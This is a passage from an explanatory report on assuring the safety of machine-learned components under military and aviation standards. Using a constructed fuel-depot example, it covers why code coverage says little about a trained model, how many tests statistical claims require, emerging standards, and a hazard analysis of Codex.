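The closest thing to design analysis is a review of the training. Nagy and Sivapragasam suggest asking where the data came from, whether there is enough of it, whether an outside party will review it, and whether conventional code could do the job. They also ask whether a corrupted message could produce inputs that the training data doesn't represent.

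Suppose the example depot trains a small model on records of 50,000 fills, and the level sensor froze in only three of them. A data review would find the shortage of frozen-sensor examples. But if all three happened at bay 1, the model might learn to respond to the bay instead of the frozen sensor, and the review wouldn't show which it had learned. With a purchased language model, the depot could probably review only its own records and instructions, because suppliers rarely release all their training data.

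### Why full code coverage says little about a model

The program that runs a neural network mostly multiplies and adds stored numbers. It performs nearly the same steps for every input, so a single test can run almost every statement. Delseny and colleagues write that data essentially determines the behavior of a learned component, whereas instructions determine the behavior of conventional software.

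Suppose a toy model has one learned value and stops a fill at the constructed depot when the vapor reading exceeds that value. The safe limit is 10. One round of training produces a value of 10, while another produces 60.

| Vapor reading | Model that learned 10 | Model that learned 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Continues | Continues |
| 80 | Stops | Stops |
| 40 | Stops | Continues, which is dangerous |

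Tests at 0 and 80 run every statement and exercise both outcomes of the only decision. Both models pass these tests, which achieve full MC/DC, the strictest coverage measure in the military guidance. The two models have identical code, so reviewing it wouldn't reveal the difference either.

In a conventional program, a reviewer can compare a limit in the code with the requirements and find, for example, a 60 that should be a 10. A large language model has billions of weights, and no requirement specifies what any of them should be. According to Khlaaf, static analysis, formal verification and comprehensive testing don't transfer to learned models, and equivalents either don't exist yet or are still in development.

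Reviewing the program that runs the model is still worthwhile. Khlaaf cites research in which a "not a number" error, the result of an invalid calculation, caused uncontrolled acceleration in an autonomous vehicle. At the example depot, a vapor reading with this error would not count as greater than 10, so the program would let the fill continue, a fault that ordinary code analysis can find.

### How far testing alone can go

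If the team can't learn enough from the weights, it can try to compensate with more tests. Testing every combination of input values is infeasible even for small models. One of Nagy and Sivapragasam's examples has 17 inputs and five possible outputs. If each input had only 10 possible values, there would be 10<sup>17</sup> combinations, and testing a million per second would take more than 3,000 years.

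The alternative is to test a sample. If the model at the constructed depot mishandles a fraction *p* of fills, the probability that it completes *n* independent fills without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, testers need enough failure-free fills to bring that probability down to 5%. This takes ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) fills, or about 3/*p* when *p* is small.

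| Claimed failure rate | Failure-free fills needed | Time at 20 fills a day |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | About 300 | 15 days |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | 5 months |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | 4 years |
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million | 410 years |

The last row matters because one in a million is roughly the upper limit for an Improbable accident on the hardware scale. A simulator that ran one fill per second could finish three million in 35 days. If one of those fills failed, the testers would need about 4.7 million fills with no second failure to make the same claim. If they retrained the model to fix the failure, they would have to restart the count.

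The formula assumes that the trials are independent. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) describes a model that detects "no entry" signs at airports from sequences of 12 camera images. The target for the component is about two failures in 10,000 flights. If one detection in 12 were enough to confirm a sign, and the misses were independent, the model could miss almost half of all images and still have less than a 2 in 10,000 chance of missing a sign. But glare on the lens could spoil all 12 images at once.

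Repeating a test adds little for the same reason. Pai notes that a model that has stopped learning always gives the same response to the same input. Language models often generate words partly at random, so their responses can vary, but repeating one situation still tests only that situation.

Testers also have to recognize every failure, and each kind of input has to appear in the tests as often as it will in use. Pai defines a model's failure probability as the combined probability of all the inputs it gets wrong, so the failure probability depends on where the model is used as well as on the model itself.

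Suppose the constructed depot's model mishandles one in 10 fills in which the level readings arrive late, and gets all other fills right. If readings arrive late in one of every 100,000 fills, the model fails in one fill in a million. At another depot with a slower network, readings arrive late in one of every 100 fills, and the same model would fail in one fill in 1,000. Three million tests without a failure at the first depot would not support using the model at the second.

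Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, found that the performance of image models declined gradually as inputs became less like the training data. A gradual decline is less dangerous than a sudden collapse, but it may be harder to notice. Software that detects unfamiliar inputs doesn't predict what the model will do with them, but it can help when there is a safe state to fall back on, such as a closed valve.

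Updating the model invalidates the assumptions, because new weights can produce mistakes on inputs that the old model handled well. A supplier that updated the model once a month would replace each version before the 35-day simulation had finished. A new instruction or tool can have a similar effect even when the weights stay the same.

The required failure rate can be much harder to meet when a model makes many decisions. Lohn calculated that a system processing 10 images per second would need an accuracy of 99.999997% to fail less than once in 1,000 hours, if every misclassified image counts as a failure. The best image classifiers in 2020 misclassified more than 1 in 100 images. Newer models may be more accurate, but the same calculation applies to them.

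Independent safeguards reduce the number of tests needed. At the constructed depot, about 3,000 clean fills could support a claim that the model fails to close the valve in fewer than one in 1,000 fills. If an independent float switch fails once in 10,000 times, overflows caused by both failing together would occur in fewer than one in 10 million fills. Showing that rate by testing the model alone would take about 30 million clean fills.

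### What military and aviation offices have proposed

The US Air Force's *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022), airworthiness advisory AA-22-02, warns that neural networks and other learning algorithms in safety-critical functions typically don't meet all of the handbook's verification expectations for software. Aircraft programs that use them may therefore need special architectures, their own tailored criteria and other ways of showing compliance. The advisory recommends consulting the Air Force's experts early in development but doesn't specify which architecture or evidence they would accept.

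Nagy has gone further and written tasks for learned software. *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023) describes 14 level-of-rigor tasks for the Navy, divided among requirements, architecture, algorithm design, algorithm code and testing. The confidence that a program needs determines which tasks apply. These stages closely match the work in Table V of the standard, but each task consists of questions that developers use to assess the learned function.

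Green also describes an attempt to cover AI in the standard itself. An Air Force command drafted MIL-STD-882F in January 2021, and its cover letter called the current guidance on AI "woefully lacking". The draft included AI in the software assurance process and defined some contractor tasks, but its AI criticality matrix and index were unfinished.

The Pentagon has since begun training engineers in a method that isn't in the published standard. *Defense Acquisition University Courses on Artificial Intelligence and System Safety Engineering* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024) describes an introductory course that covers a criticality index for machine-learning functions and evidence that a program has completed AI level-of-rigor tasks. The course takes its requirements from MIL-STD-882E with Change 1 and adds separate guidance on machine learning. Engineers can use these ideas, but the course doesn't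 change what a contract requires.

Mutuel reports that the Army's aviation safety office is adapting its software regulation, and that the changes will cover the severity criteria, the level of rigor and the assessment of defects as well as the criteria for control authority. The briefing also identifies safety concerns throughout a model's life, including the need for independent models for training and testing, limits on removing parts of a trained model to make it smaller, and monitoring after deployment.

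Mutuel recommends adding system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to the hazard analysis. STPA looks for unsafe control actions, including those that occur when no component has failed. An analyst at the example depot would ask what happens if the command to open the valve is missing, harmful in the circumstances, badly timed, or active for the wrong length of time. The answers could show that the depot needs an interlock, but not how often the model sends an unsafe command. Mutuel considers such methods worth pursuing but not a complete solution.

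A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, is writing a separate civil aviation standard for learned software. The committee first analyzed why engineers couldn't reliably use existing standards for AI, a step that SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* describes as necessary before writing a new one.

EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) says the draft opened for public comment on 1 August 2025. Slides from the same month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target publication date. It is unclear whether the committee met that target. EUROCAE lists two companion documents for June 2027. One provides supporting information, and the other analyzes gaps in how the standard handles reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Those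 gaps could matter for language models because developers commonly use reinforcement learning late in training.

The new aviation approach may bring back the failure probabilities that software standards have avoided. Pai expects regulators to require both a level of development rigor and a numerical safety target for learned components. Such a target would be credible only to the extent that the assumptions behind the component's tests hold.

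### A hazard analysis for models that write code

In *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (2022), Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues at OpenAI adapted the military approach to Codex, an early model that wrote computer code. They kept the four severity levels but added harms such as discrimination, manipulation and errors that affect many people. They then combined severity with a probability from Frequent (A) to Improbable (E), as engineers do for hardware.

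The hazard analysis of Codex had no failure record to take probabilities from, so it began with tests of the model's abilities. Codex did well with two or three related variables but struggled with four or more, and it failed at code in which several processes had to run together. These results informed the ratings of individual hazards.

| Hazard | Rating before controls | Examples of controls | Rating after controls |
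|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious users build weapons or other safety-critical systems | 1E | Limits on use and on generating helper functions | 3E |
| Codex writes code that encodes bias | 2B | Usage policies and blocked outputs | 2C |
| Codex adds defects to code that already has a bug | 2B | Code-checking tools and targeted training | 2C |

Under the framework's decision rules, a 2B rating means that operations must stop until the problem is fixed, while senior managers may accept a 2C. One step in estimated probability therefore decides whether the product can stay in use, and the worked example includes no measurements to support that step. The first row is also hard to follow, because limiting use might make a weapon less likely, but the rating changes the severity and leaves the probability at E.

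The E rating depended on Codex being too weak to design such systems. Coding models have improved greatly since 2022, so the rating can't carry over to a newer model. Khlaaf and colleagues anticipated this problem and called for continuous evaluation of the model's capabilities.

Their analysis ranks hazards by severity and probability, not by how much control the software has. This is understandable for a general code-writing model, because the same suggestion could end up in an invoice program or a valve controller, and only the valve controller would control a hazard. Once a team puts the code into a particular controller, the team can assign a control category in the usual way.

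In her 2023 report, Khlaaf criticized the earlier framework for not making clear how to assess risk across many applications and for listing hazard sources too generally for a systematic search. Her proposed operating domains make that search more concrete, but they don't solve the problem of probability, which she says is still open and leaves outside the report's scope.

### Should the depot accept the risk, restrict the model or change the tasks?

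One option is to use the model with index 1 and document the missing work as a High risk, as Table VI requires. The best argument for this is that the program openly acknowledges that a test report doesn't replace code analysis, and a senior official outside the program decides whether the benefits justify the risk. The risk might be worth accepting if the model handles an emergency better than any available alternative.

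The main objection is that the High rating could become a formality. If no program can complete the tasks for a trained model, every index 1 model gets the same rating, however carefully its developers tested it. Nagy and Sivapragasam also describe a program manager who accepts the risk under pressure to meet a military requirement, and a user who assumes the AI is safe and doesn't know that the rigor is missing. The user representative's agreement means little if the representative doesn't understand which tasks the team couldn't complete.

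Another option is to keep trained models out of control categories 1 and 2. At the constructed depot, an interlock and redundant hardware cutoffs would put the model in category 3. This option requires no new science. Engineers can analyze the interlock fully, and the cutoffs make a fire less likely even if the model performs worse than its tests suggested.

The category change solves only part of the problem. A Catastrophic function in category 3 has index 2, which still requires design analysis. If reviewers decide that examining the training data doesn't meet that requirement, the missing work is a Serious risk. A Critical function in category 3 has index 3, which doesn't require design analysis. The approach also works only for jobs where someone can write rules for the safeguards. An interlock can check a hose contact, but it may not be able to check whether a model has correctly recognized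 a person in a camera image.

The third option is to write new tasks for learned software, as Nagy, the Army and the aviation committee are doing. A model's behavior depends largely on data, so examining the data and testing the behavior makes more sense than repeating a code review that reveals little. New tasks would also give a careful developer credit that isn't available under Table VI.

The main objection is that a program's staff could complete every new task and still not know what the model had learned. There is also little evidence about how many dangerous faults these tasks would find. The evidence for the conventional tasks is limited too, but a reviewer can at least compare conventional code directly with the requirements.

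A program can try the third option without waiting for a new standard by seeking approval for its own version of Table V. For a trained model, officials would have to decide whether data review and behavioral testing can count as equal to code analysis. At the constructed depot, they could approve these tasks as additional evidence while still requiring the interlock and cutoffs, so that preventing a fire doesn't depend on whether they judged the model correctly.
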